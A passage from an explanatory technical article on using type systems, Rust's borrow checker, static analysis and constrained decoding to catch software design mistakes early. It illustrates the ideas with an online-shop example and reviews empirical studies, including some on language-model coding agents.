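# Type systems, static analysis and executable specifications as early feedback on software design

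## What is design-level feedback, and why does it usually arrive late?

Software design means deciding which parts a program has, what each part does, and what each may assume about the others. Design-level feedback is information that shows whether those decisions were good. It arrives more slowly than feedback about many other programming mistakes. A compiler reports a misspelled keyword within seconds, but a team may learn that it divided a program badly only months later, when a small change turns out to need edits in twenty files.

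Several kinds of tools might provide some of that information earlier. Type systems and other forms of static analysis examine source code without running it. Executable specifications state what a program should do in a form that a machine can check against the program or a model of it. Most of these tools are decades old, but language models now write code in a loop, reading error messages as they go, so it matters a good deal which mistakes produce an error message and when.

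### Modules and the decisions they hide

A module is a part of a program with its own task. Other parts use it only through its interface, which consists of the functions they may call and what those functions accept and return. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) treated a module as a "responsibility assignment" rather than a stretch of code, and asked how programmers should divide a program into modules.

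Parnas's example is a small indexing program. It reads lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line (by repeatedly moving the first word to the end), and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. Parnas divided the program into modules in two ways. The first design has a module for each processing step (input, shifting, alphabetizing and output) and a controller that runs them in turn. These modules share tables in memory, so their code relies on details such as how many characters fit in one machine word. In the second design, only a line-storage module depends on those details, and the other modules call its functions to fetch a given character of a given word. Parnas then listed five decisions that might well change and compared how far each change would spread in the two designs.

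| Decision that changes | Modules to edit, design by processing steps | Modules to edit, design by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | One | One |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | One |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | Every module | One |
| Storing an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Three | One |
| Alphabetizing the whole list at once | At least the alphabetizer and output | One |

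He advised starting from a list of decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each one to a module that hides it from the others. Programmers call this information hiding.

Both designs work. Parnas points out that the two could even be identical once assembled into a running program, with the same algorithms and data layout. In that case, no test that runs the program could distinguish the good division from the bad one. The difference would affect only people who have to read or change the code.

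Parnas also made a small mistake in his own better design. He specified the order in which the shifting module delivers its shifts, which was more than other modules needed. This ruled out a version that produces the shifts already alphabetized, leaving the alphabetizer nothing to do. He noticed this only in hindsight and classed it as a design error.

### An online shop with six rules

Suppose a company runs an online shop with four modules. The orders module records what customers want, payments charges and refunds them through an outside payment provider, shipping sends the parcels, and storage reads and writes the database. The programmers want six rules to hold:

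1. No code uses a customer number as an order number.
2. The shop ships only paid orders.
3. Only the storage module talks to the database.
4. Refunds never exceed the payment.
5. Two workers (copies of the shipping program running in parallel) never both ship the same order.
6. A programmer can add a second payment provider by changing only the payments module.

An invariant is a statement about a program that must hold at every point, or at every point of a stated kind. Rule 4 is an example: after every refund, the total refunded on an order is at most what the customer paid. A cross-module invariant is one that no module can keep or break alone. Rule 2 is a cross-module invariant, and a misunderstanding between programmers can break it. Suppose the payments module marks an order as paid when the card company approves the charge, but the programmer who wrote the shipping module thought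 the mark meant that the money had arrived. The shop then ships goods nobody has paid for, even though each module matches its own description.

Bugs that span several pieces of code are common. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a review of bug fixes in 2017. In some categories, including security issues and data races (where two threads access the same data at once and at least one writes to it), over half of the fixes were for bugs whose path ran through more than one procedure. Procedures are smaller than modules, so this is only a rough guide to how often bugs cross module boundaries.

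Unlike rules 1 to 5, rule 6 describes a future edit rather than the running shop at a particular moment. It applies Parnas's criterion to one decision, the choice of payment provider. The shop could follow rules 1 to 5 and serve every customer correctly for years while rule 6 was false.

### How long a mistake stays hidden

Feedback delay is the time, or the amount of further code written, between a mistake and the first sign of it. A compiler reports a missing bracket within seconds because it cannot read the file. A type error, such as adding a date to a price, shows up about as quickly in a language that checks types before the program runs. In other languages, it shows up only when someone runs that line. A wrong calculation shows up when a test exercises it, which may be on the next test run, or never if nobody wrote one.

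After that, users run into the mistake. In 2014 the "goto fail" bug caused a widely used implementation of SSL, a protocol for securing internet connections, to accept invalid certificates. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives it as an example of a bug that reached production even though tools can often detect such bugs statically and a reader of the code would find them obvious.

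A poor module boundary shows up as a change that takes more work than it should, not as a distinct failure, so the feedback is delayed until somebody wants to make such a change. The web browser Mozilla is a known case. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* used maps of the dependencies between parts to compare Mozilla with the Linux operating system, then followed a redesign that was meant to make Mozilla more modular after the whole browser had already been built. Continuously measuring a system's structure ought to help, but most measurement happens after the damage. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies of how software structure decays and counted 54 metrics and 31 measurement techniques. Most of the tools it covered detect problems, and few support prevention or ongoing repair.

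Delay can make a design mistake harder to repair. Suppose the shop's payments module returns the first provider's own receipt, with that provider's field names, and other code reads those fields. On the first day, one file in the orders module does so, and a repair touches two files, that one and the payments file. If three more files start to read the receipt each week, then after eight weeks 25 files depend on it and the repair touches 26. Fixing the missing bracket would still take one edit in one file. So would fixing a clumsy loop deep inside the payments module, since no other file relies on how the loop works. By this count, a repair grows only when more code comes to depend on the mistake.

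The usual claim is much broader. O'Reilly's *Testing Overview*, a chapter by Google engineers, says that a bug becomes more expensive the later it is caught, in many cases exponentially. DORA's *Pervasive security* makes the same point about design, warning that teams discover architectural flaws when they are expensive to fix if they test only after development.

The evidence for an exponential rise is poor. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for it to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and its related works. The book's figures came from large systems of the 1970s. One later paper listed nine sets of numbers as "studies", but only one was based on real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

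Menzies and colleagues then analysed 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged when they introduced and removed each defect and how long removal took. Design defects took a median of 11 minutes each to remove in design review, 17 in integration testing and 14 in acceptance testing with users. The only statistically significant rise was for defects from the planning phase, which took 24 minutes in unit testing compared with 8 in requirements review.

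That is good evidence against an exponential law for ordinary defects, but much weaker evidence about module boundaries. The projects were small, with medians of about 4,200 lines of code and 61 days, and the data stop before delivery. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews, developed by the employer of two of the researchers. The researchers disclose this and argue that the method mostly improves record-keeping. Most importantly, they counted as defects only the changes a product needed in order to be correct. Parnas's design by processing steps was correct, so it would never have appeared in the log. The narrower claim, that repair effort grows with the number of dependents, is plausible because each dependent may need to change too, but these data neither confirm nor refute it.

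Developers are also less likely to act on feedback that arrives late. Facebook's engineers at first ran Infer, a static analysis tool, overnight on the company's whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When the engineers had Infer comment on each code change during review instead, the fix rate rose above 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. Developers explained that to act on an overnight report they had to put aside their current problem and recall the details of another, often in code they no longer worked on. This was a policy change at one company, not a controlled experiment, but a rise from near zero to 70% is hard to attribute to chance.

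### Static checks, run-time checks and their errors

A static check examines source code without running it. A run-time check examines the program as it runs, and so covers only the runs that happen. An ordinary test is a run-time check on inputs that somebody chose. The main tools for shortening the delay are these:

- A type checker is a static check that code uses each value only in ways its declared or inferred type allows.
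- The borrow checker, part of the compiler for the Rust language, enforces which code may read, change or free a value, and when.
- A linter searches source code for forbidden patterns.
- A dependency rule sets out which modules may import or call which others, and a tool compares the code with it.
- A contract attaches conditions to a function or object that must hold before a call, after it, or throughout.
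- A property-based test states a general property and tries it on many generated inputs.
- A formal specification describes the program in a language with exact mathematical meaning, open to proof or exhaustive search.

A check is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule it checks, and complete if it never rejects a program that keeps the rule. Either property is easy to get alone. For rule 2, a check that rejects every program containing shipping code is sound, because it rejects every program that could ship an unpaid order. A check that accepts every program is complete. Neither check is useful. However, for nearly any interesting question about what a program does when it runs, Rice's theorem, a standard result of computability theory, rules out a check that is sound, complete and certain to finish.

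Toolmakers therefore have to choose which error to risk. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the result of verification is either that the program is right or that it might be wrong, while the result of linting is either that the program is wrong or that it might be right. An ordinary test suite is closer to linting, because a failure normally indicates a real mistake but a pass doesn't show that the program is right.

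The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University reverses the definitions of "sound" and "complete" given above. In that standard, a "complete" tool misses no violations and a "sound" tool raises no false alarms. Comparing tools therefore requires knowing which convention each vendor follows.

### Would a coding agent need less foresight?

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly edits files, runs commands and reads the results. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when such an agent has to build on its own earlier design. It contains 36 problems, split into a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

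One of the problems is to build a tool for searching source code. The tool must handle Python at stage 1, JavaScript and C++ at stage 2, and Go, Rust and Java at stage 5. An agent that hard-codes the details of Python at the start faces rewrites at stages 2 and 5, while an agent that starts with an extensible parser interface avoids them. The difference may not show at stage 1, because both versions can handle Python correctly.

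Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages, and no model solved a problem from start to finish. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated. The researchers call this structural erosion. Their score measures functions, not module boundaries, so it is indirect evidence about design, but the result fits their observation that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions.

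Often no person examines the design choice either. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues on how coding agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as architectural decisions. In that work, rewording the prompt was enough to produce structurally different systems for the same task.

A reactive agent chooses each step from the latest feedback, without working out later consequences. Such an agent seems a poor choice for building the shop, because it could write code that returns the raw payment receipt on the first day and see no sign of a problem for eight weeks. But if an error appeared as soon as it wrote that code, it could fix the mistake while one file depended on it instead of 25. Would an agent need less foresight if design errors always appeared immediately?

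Experience at Google gives some reason to think so. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) draws on a decade of the company's work against common safety and security defects, and argues that programming languages, libraries and build tools should be responsible for safety and security invariants. Like the shop's rules 1 to 5, people can state those invariants in advance, and they hold or fail for the program as it stands. Rule 6 is about an edit that nobody has made yet, so somebody had to guess that the shop would one day want a second payment provider before anyone could write the rule.

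## How can a type system or borrow checker reject a broken cross-module rule?

A module's interface usually includes function signatures, which give the types of the values that each function accepts and returns. A type checker compares every function call with the function's signature, even if different people wrote the call and the function in different modules. So if programmers can express a cross-module rule as a difference between types, they can get an immediate error when code breaks it. Four techniques for doing this cover rules 1 and 2 of the shop. The examples are in Rust, but many other statically typed languages offer some version of the first three.

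### Separate types for customer and order numbers

If the shop keeps customer numbers and order numbers as plain integers, a type checker has no grounds to reject a call that mixes them up. Programmers can enforce rule 1 by wrapping each integer in a type of its own:

```rust
struct CustomerId(u64);
struct OrderId(u64);

fn cancel(order: OrderId) { /* ... */ }

fn close_account(customer: CustomerId) {
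    cancel(customer);   // error: expected `OrderId`, found `CustomerId`
}
```

The programmer ezyang (2010) recommends a separate wrapper type for each way of interpreting the same data. For example, physical and virtual memory addresses are both pointers, but code that confuses them is wrong. Wrappers also remove operations that make no sense. Krycho points out in *Friendly Little Wrapper Types* that nobody should measure the length of a user's identifier or take a substring of it, even if it is stored as a string.

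A wrapper type only helps while the values stay wrapped. In *Names are not type safety*, King (2020) describes a wrapper called `ArgumentName` in her employer's codebase. Every piece of code that received an `ArgumentName` immediately unwrapped it, so the type prevented nothing, and she calls it "useless noise". The shop would have the same problem if its programmers kept turning customer numbers back into integers, because they could then wrap one of those integers as an order number without any error.

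### A list of cases that the compiler can check

A true-or-false field called `paid` cannot show whether the card company has only approved the charge or the money has arrived, the two meanings that the shop's programmers confused. A sum type can, because it gives a fixed list of forms that a value may take:

```rust
enum Payment { Unpaid, Approved, Received }

fn may_ship(payment: Payment) -> bool {
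    match payment {
        Payment::Unpaid => false,
        Payment::Approved => false,
        Payment::Received => true,
    }
}
```

The `match` expression picks a branch according to the form of the value, and Rust requires the branches to cover every form. Suppose the programmers later add a fourth form, `Disputed`, for charges that a customer has challenged with the bank. `may_ship` then stops compiling, with an error that names the missing case. So does every other `match` on a payment that lacks it, whether in the refund code or the code that emails customers. Programmers call this exhaustiveness checking. A catch-all branch turns off this check for later forms, so with `_ => true` the code would still compile and the shop would ship orders with disputed payments.

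King compares two ways of representing a whole number from one to five: a sum type with five named cases, and a wrapped integer. A function that turns the number into "first", "second" and so on needs five branches for the sum type. For the wrapped integer it needs a sixth, which reports an impossible value, because the compiler treats the value inside as an ordinary integer. If somebody extends the range to six, the compiler rejects the sum-type function, but the integer version still compiles and fails when the program passes it a six.

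Exhaustiveness checking makes it quicker to find the places that need a change, but it doesn't reduce their number. If 25 files contain a `match` on the payment provider, adding a second provider produces errors in 25 files. This is a good way to discover that rule 6 is false, but it works only on the day of the change, when all 25 files already exist.

### A value that proves a check was made

Programs often check a value in one place and rely on the check somewhere else. In *Parse, don't validate*, King (2019) uses a program that reads a list of configuration directories and takes the first one as its cache. One function reads the list and stops the program if the list is empty. The main function then takes the first element, but the list still has an ordinary list type, so the code has to handle an empty list that should never occur. If someone later deletes the check, the main function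 still compiles.

King's solution is to have the checking function return a different type, a non-empty list, which stores the first element separately from the rest and so cannot be empty. If somebody deletes the check, the function can no longer return a non-empty list. Its return type has to change, and the main function fails to compile. King calls this parsing, meaning that it turns less structured input into more structured output, so the result keeps the information gained from the check.

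Some rules have no convenient structure of this kind. King's example is an integer that must lie in a particular range, for which she suggests a type that only one module can construct. The shop could use one for the quantity of an item in an order:

```rust
mod orders {
    pub struct Quantity(u32);   // other modules cannot reach the number inside

    impl Quantity {
        pub fn parse(text: &str) -> Option<Quantity> {
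            let n: u32 = text.parse().ok()?;
            if n >= 1 && n <= 99 { Some(Quantity(n)) } else { None }
        }
    }
}
```

Code in the shipping module cannot write `Quantity(500)`, because the compiler rejects any use of the constructor outside `orders`. If `parse` is the only public function that creates a `Quantity`, any function that receives one can rely on the check in `parse`.

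The guarantee now depends on the `orders` module being correct, so it is weaker than that of the non-empty list. King shows how easily such a guarantee can fail with an example from Haskell, where a programmer can ask the compiler to generate a function that reads a value back from text. When she did this for a non-empty list built as a wrapper, the generated function skipped the check and produced an empty list. Still, programmers only have to search one module for mistakes like this, and King suggests testing that module heavily.

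Privacy is also relevant to rule 6. If the fields of the first provider's receipt had been private to the payments module, the first outside file to read them would have failed to compile, giving a reactive agent the early error it needed. Rust makes the fields of a new type private unless a programmer marks them public. But an agent that wants to read a field can remove the error by adding the word `pub`, so the compiler enforces the decision to hide the receipt format only until someone reverses it.

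### Shipping only a paid order

Rule 2 requires payment to come before shipping. *Mechanisms for Compile-Time Enforcement of Security* (Strom, 1983) describes a language, built at IBM, whose compiler guarantees that the operations on each variable follow a permitted sequence along every path through the program. Strom and Yemini developed the idea in *Typestate* (1986). An object's type determines which operations it can ever permit, and its typestate determines which of those it permits at a given point. For example, a program may read a file after opening it, but not after closing it.

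The compiler checks this by following each variable through the code and updating its typestate after each operation. Where two paths meet, it keeps only what is true on both. If one branch of a condition gives a variable a value and the other doesn't, the compiler treats the variable as having no value afterwards.

Few mainstream languages track typestate directly, but programmers can get much of the effect by giving each state its own type:

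```rust
mod payments {
    pub struct UnpaidOrder { id: OrderId }
    pub struct PaidOrder { id: OrderId }

    pub fn take_payment(order: UnpaidOrder)
        -> Result<PaidOrder, UnpaidOrder> { /* ... */ }
}

mod shipping {
    pub fn ship(order: PaidOrder) { /* ... */ }
}
```

The function `take_payment` returns a `PaidOrder` if the payment succeeds and the original `UnpaidOrder` if it fails. Passing an `UnpaidOrder` to `ship` is a type error. Only the payments module can construct a `PaidOrder`, so code in other modules cannot ship an order that has not gone through the payments module.

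Rule 2 was a cross-module invariant. With the new types, the payments module must create a `PaidOrder` only when the customer has paid, and the compiler checks the rule everywhere else. The types don't resolve the original misunderstanding. If `take_payment` returns a `PaidOrder` as soon as the card company approves the charge, the program compiles and the shop again ships goods nobody has paid for. Separate `ApprovedOrder` and `ReceivedOrder` types would fix this, but somebody would first have to notice that "paid" had two meanings.

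Typestate is also hard to check. Suppose two variables refer to the same order and the program ships it through one of them. A checker that tracks each variable separately would still treat the other as a paid order waiting to ship. Kellogg, Shadab and colleagues explain in *Accumulation Analysis* (2022) that a sound check generally needs precise information about which variables refer to the same object. That information takes a lot of computation to obtain, which has limited the use of sound typestate checkers.

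Rust avoids the difficulty in this example because passing an order to `ship` moves the order into the function. If the next line uses the same variable, the compiler rejects it as a "use of moved value". A worker therefore cannot ship the same `PaidOrder` value twice by accident.

### What happens when the program reloads the order?

Orders last longer than the program run that creates them. Suppose the payments module creates a `PaidOrder` on Monday, the storage module writes a row with the word "paid" to the database, and the program exits. On Tuesday, a shipping worker reads the row. The type checker examined the source code, which doesn't determine what the row contains on Tuesday. An employee may have refunded the order overnight or edited the table by hand.

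So the program has to check again when it loads the order. Only the payments module can construct a `PaidOrder`, so the storage module passes the row to a function there, which looks at the payment status and returns a sum type:

```rust
pub enum LoadedOrder { Unpaid(UnpaidOrder), Paid(PaidOrder) }

pub fn restore(row: Row) -> Result<LoadedOrder, BadRow> { /* ... */ }
```

A shipping worker has to `match` on the result to get a `PaidOrder`. The run-time check determines whether the order is paid, and the type checker makes sure the code handles both outcomes. King's advice on parsing applies to databases as much as to web forms, because both deliver plain bytes from outside the program. A general-purpose library that fills in any type from a row with matching columns would bypass the check, much as the generated Haskell function did.

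The result of a correct check can go out of date if the rule depends on more than the value being checked. A rule that a quantity must be between 1 and 99 depends only on the number, so a quantity of three will always pass. The ploeh blog's *Validation and business rules* (2023) contrasts such self-contained conditions with the question of whether a restaurant can seat a party, which depends on the tables, the opening hours and the other reservations. Whether a customer has paid is a similar question, so a `PaidOrder` value records only that the customer had paid when the program checked.

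This is why types alone cannot enforce rule 5. Two workers can load the same row a moment apart, get a `PaidOrder` each, and ship two parcels, even though each worker's code type-checks. The shop also needs a run-time mechanism, such as a database operation that changes the row from "paid" to "shipping" in one indivisible step and succeeds for only one of the workers.

### Ownership and borrowing

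Giving an order away when calling `ship` is part of Rust's ownership system, which the borrow checker enforces. Its main purpose is to manage memory safely. In C, a programmer must free each block of memory exactly once and never use it afterwards, and the compiler does not check either. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, summarise Rust's alternative in three rules:

- Every value has exactly one owner at a time.
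- Assigning a value to another variable moves it, and the old variable becomes unusable. (Simple values such as integers are an exception, since Rust copies them.)
- Code can borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without owning it. At any time there may be many references that only read the value, or one that can change it, but never both.

A short function from Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, breaks the third rule. A language model wrote it to remove a fixed-length header from a message and format the rest for a log:

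```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    // 1. tag is a reference to the start of msg
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];
    // 2. drain deletes the header from msg
    msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);
    // 3. the code reads tag again
    let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
    // (the remaining lines format the message)
}
```

In step 1, `tag` borrows `msg` for reading. It is a slice, which refers to part of the text without copying it. In step 2, `drain` must borrow `msg` for writing because it changes the text. Rust would allow this if `tag` were not used again, because a borrow ends after its last use. But step 3 uses `tag` again, so the reading borrow is still active when the writing borrow begins, and the compiler rejects the function.

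The error points to a real bug. Suppose the message is "HIGH disk full" and the header is its first five characters. After `drain` deletes the header, the remaining text moves to the front of the same memory. If Rust accepted the program, `tag` would now refer to "disk ", and the function would log an urgent message as an ordinary one. Adding `.to_string()` to the first step fixes this by making `tag` a copy that owns its characters, so `drain` cannot affect them.

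All of this happens inside one function, but the same rules apply between modules because function signatures include them. A signature shows whether a function reads a value, changes it or takes it over completely. The compiler can then check each caller against the signature alone:

```rust
let address = order.address();     // a reference into order
storage::archive(order);           // error: order moves while borrowed
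shipping::print_label(address);
```

Here `archive` takes over the order and may free its memory, which would leave `address` referring to freed memory. Programmers call this mistake use after free. In C, whoever wrote `archive` could only warn callers in a comment, but the Rust compiler reports an error in the caller's module, even if the programmer who wrote the call has never read the code of `archive`.

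The third rule also prevents data races, because it never lets one thread write to a value while another is using it. If several threads need to change the same data, the programmer has to protect it with something like a lock, which lets only one thread write at a time.

Borrow errors are sometimes feedback on a design. Liu and colleagues describe a loop that reads words and adds a reference to each one to a list. Each word is freed at the end of its iteration, so the list would be full of references to freed memory. The programmer has to change the type of the list so that it owns its words, which is a decision about which part of the program keeps the data. Changing the line that reads the words does not help. The compiler reports the error as soon as the programmer compiles the loop, before anything else depends on the list.

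However, many mistakes between modules have nothing to do with memory. Suppose one thread locks an order and then waits for the stock list, while another has locked the stock list and waits for the order. Neither can continue, but Rust still compiles a program with this deadlock. It also compiles a refund function that adds where it should subtract. Liu and colleagues used a language model to translate 104 short C programs into Rust. On average, 95.5% of the translations compiled, but only 81.1% produced the right output in their tests. The borrow checker's rules also apply only within a single running program, so it cannot help with the two shipping workers if they run as separate processes and share only a database.

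Some tasks, such as communicating with hardware, cannot be done entirely in safe Rust. For these, a programmer can use raw pointers inside an `unsafe` block. The borrow checker does not track raw pointers, so the programmer is responsible for following the rules.

### Arithmetic in types

Rule 4 limits refunds to the amount of the payment. Distinct types for payments and refunds would stop code from confusing the two, but an ordinary type checker cannot compare the amounts because it treats every integer alike.

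A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. If a customer has paid P and the shop has already refunded R, the type of the next refund could be:

`{ a : int | 0 <= a && a <= P - R }`

This is the type of integers *a* that are at least zero and at most P − R. A refinement type checker, such as Liquid Haskell, accepts a call to the refund function only if it can prove that the amount meets this condition. Programmers usually make that proof possible by adding an `if` that compares the amount with P − R before the call. The checker also has to prove that the refund preserves rule 4. The new total is R + *a*, and *a* ≤ P − R, so R + *a* ≤ R + (P − R) = P. A solver can prove this automatically.

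Dependent types go further and let a type contain any value from the program. The type of a list can include its length, so that joining a list of length *m* to one of length *n* must give a list of length *m* + *n*. In dependently typed languages such as Lean and Agda, a type can express almost any mathematical statement, and a program of that type is a proof of the statement.

Programmers have to write the conditions behind these guarantees, and a condition in one function's signature tends to require matching conditions in the functions that call it. Solvers are reliable for sums and comparisons but can fail or run out of time when variables are multiplied together, as they might be if the shop refunds a percentage of a discounted price. With dependent types, programmers often have to write the proofs themselves and repair them when the code changes. King considers a fully precise type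 impractical in ordinary Haskell, even for a simple range of integers.

For most shops, a `RefundAmount` type that only the payments module can construct would be the easier choice. The module would compare the amounts at run time. Even a proof would not remove the need for run-time protection, because P and R come from the database. If two staff members each refund £60 of a £100 payment at the same moment, both programs may read R = 0. Both amounts then satisfy the condition, and the customer receives £120.

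### Type checkers that let some errors through

In the examples so far, the whole program has types and the checker enforces them. Much existing code was written without types. Gradual typing lets programmers add types to such code one part at a time. TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, does this with the type `any`. The checker allows any operation on an `any` value and lets code pass it anywhere.

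This can leave a cross-module rule unchecked. If the shipping module has types but the payments module doesn't, an order from payments may have the type `any`. The call to `ship` then compiles whether or not the order is paid.

TypeScript is also deliberately unsound, meaning that it accepts some programs that break its own typing rules. Consider a program that receives an order as text:

```typescript
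const order = JSON.parse(text) as PaidOrder;
ship(order);
```

`as PaidOrder` makes the checker treat the result as a paid order without checking the text, which could describe an unpaid one. TypeScript removes the types when it produces JavaScript, so they aren't checked when the program runs either. *Wrap Early Unwrap Late*, an episode of the Elm Radio podcast about the Elm language, describes this as an essential difference between the two languages. Elm has no such casts, so if only one module can construct a type, programmers can be sure that every value of that type came from that module.

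Even rule 1 needs more care in TypeScript. The language compares most types by structure rather than name, so it treats two aliases for `number` as the same type. Programmers have to add an artificial difference, often called a brand, to make the checker distinguish customer numbers from order numbers.

There are good reasons to accept these gaps. An unsound checker still catches many mistakes, and few companies with a lot of JavaScript would adopt a checker that required them to rewrite all of it first. A gradual type system can be sound if it adds run-time checks wherever typed and untyped code meet, as Typed Racket does, but those checks can slow a program down considerably.

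### Evidence from code that people wrote

To find out how many, Gao, Bird and Barr took a random sample of 400 fixed bugs from JavaScript projects on GitHub (*To Type or Not to Type*, 2017). They called these public bugs because each had reached a shared repository, where other developers could run into it. For each bug, they went back to the code just before the fix and added type annotations to the part the fix had changed. They then ran TypeScript 2.0 and Flow 0.30, a similar checker from Facebook, to see whether either reported an error.

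TypeScript and Flow each caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 18.5%). They caught mostly the same bugs, with 63 different ones between them. The annotations were short, averaging 2.4 tokens (words or symbols of code) per bug for TypeScript and 1.7 for Flow.

The result depended heavily on what the type system could express. TypeScript 2.0 added an option to distinguish values that are always present from values that may be missing. With it, TypeScript caught 60 bugs, 22 more than version 1.8 could catch. Of the bugs that neither checker caught, 78% were failures to implement the specification correctly. The next largest group were strings with the wrong contents, such as a bad web address, which the checkers missed because they treat all strings alike.

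The sample left out bugs that developers had found and fixed before sharing their code. A type checker would catch many of those, so 15% is probably too low in that respect. However, the researchers had seen the fix before they chose the annotations, which may have inflated the estimate. They also assumed that the original developers would have annotated the code thoroughly and fixed every type error.

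The estimate also covers only adding types to existing code, not designing a program around them. Annotating the shop's `paid` field as a boolean would not have revealed that it had two meanings, but a sum type might have. Some of the failures to follow a specification might have become type errors in a program designed as King recommends, but nobody knows how many. The study also provides little evidence about cross-module rules, because the median project had only 1,736 lines, the median fix changed six lines, and most fixes stayed within a single scope, such as one function.

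Google has published figures for a much larger program, the Android operating system. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, November 2025) compares changes written in Rust and C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. The largest difference was in how often developers undid a change after accepting it. For medium and large changes, this rollback rate was about four times lower in Rust. C++ also has static types, so the comparison is about what Rust adds, including the borrow checker.

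The difference in memory errors was larger still. Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. It was in an `unsafe` block, and Google fixed it before release. Google's historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million lines. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its vulnerabilities, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. A large gap is also expected, because the Rust compiler rejects most of these errors.

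The rollback and review figures are harder to interpret. Google did not assign changes to languages at random. Vander Stoep tried to make the comparison fair by grouping changes by size and counting only those by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But teams may choose Rust for new components and keep C++ for old ones, where changes are riskier because more code depends on them. Developers who took up Rust early may also differ from those who didn't. Vander Stoep suspects that growing expertise explains why Rust's review times improved so much between 2023 and 2024, in which case the figures partly measure skill. The post gives ratios but not the underlying rollback rates, and Google is explaining the benefits of its own policy in it.

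Researchers can sometimes test such alternative explanations one at a time. For example, static types might help developers only because they let editors suggest better completions. A 2015 study by Fischer examined this explanation, and *To Type or Not to Type* (2021), It Will Never Work in Theory's commentary on the paper by Gao and colleagues, reports that it appears to be wrong. Google has published no comparable test for Rust. Rollbacks are also a poor measure of module boundaries, since developers have little reason to undo a working change, even if it spreads the first payment provider's field names into another file.

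## When should compiler errors reach a language model?

A compiler reports the type errors described so far only when somebody runs it. A language model writes code from left to right in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word, but a compiler needs a finished program. If the model makes a type error on line 5 of a 200-line file, the compiler usually reports it only after the model has written line 200. By then, much of the file may depend on the mistake.

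Researchers have tried to shorten this delay by checking each token before adding it to the program and, more recently, by compiling the unfinished program while the model is still writing it. The second approach has worked better so far.

### Waiting for a finished file or edit

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes a whole file, a program compiles it, and any errors go into the next prompt. This works with every model and every compiler.

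An agent that makes small edits can get feedback sooner by checking the file after each one. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues tested this in *SWE-agent* (2024), with an agent that used GPT-4 Turbo to fix reported problems in Python projects. Whenever the agent changed a file, the edit command ran a linter. If the linter found a new error, such as wrong indentation, the command undid the edit and showed the agent the error. The agent solved 18.0% of 300 tasks with the linter and 15.0% without it. The difference is only nine tasks, so chance may account for part of it, and GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old. The linter also checked only one file at a time, so it could not tell whether a call matched a function in another module.

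### Checking every token

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the surrounding software draws one. Constrained decoding then checks whether the program, with that token added, can still be completed into a valid one. If it can't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

Early versions enforced only syntax. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that syntax caused just 6% of the compiler errors in TypeScript code from six models. The rest were type errors, so they extended the check to types. One of their examples is a function that has got this far:

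```typescript
const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` requires a string, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B continued `parseInt(num` with `, 10)`, which is a type error. An ordinary type checker can't judge `parseInt(num` because the program is incomplete and could still become valid. For example, the model could write `.toString()` next, which converts the number to a string. The constrainer (the software that checks the tokens) therefore searches for operations that turn the current type into the required one. It allows the dot because it finds `.toString()`, and it blocks the comma because that would leave a number as the argument. CodeLlama then completed the function correctly.

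Mündler and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. When models wrote functions or translated them from Python, compiler errors fell by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B writing HumanEval functions. The median time per function rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

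Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same constrainer and the same six models and got the opposite result. Models passed more tests without the constrainer in all 24 combinations of model, exercise collection and randomness setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without the constrainer and 72.3% with it.

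The results probably conflict because the two teams applied the constrainer differently. Mündler and colleagues first let each model write freely and kept every program that compiled. They used the constrainer only to regenerate the programs that had failed, to estimate how a constrainer for the whole of TypeScript would perform. This gave each failed program a second attempt, and the constrainer could not spoil a program that already compiled. Biagiola and colleagues applied it to every program from the first token. Their result is the better guide to using this constrainer all the time, while the earlier result suggests that it can be useful for a retry after ordinary compilation fails.

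### How a constraint can make code worse

Biagiola and colleagues blame the constrainer's incompleteness, meaning that it rejects some valid programs. The constrainer has about 11,000 lines of code and covers only part of TypeScript, while Microsoft's TypeScript compiler has over 427,000. For example, the constrainer rejects calls to a function that the file defines further down, which TypeScript allows.

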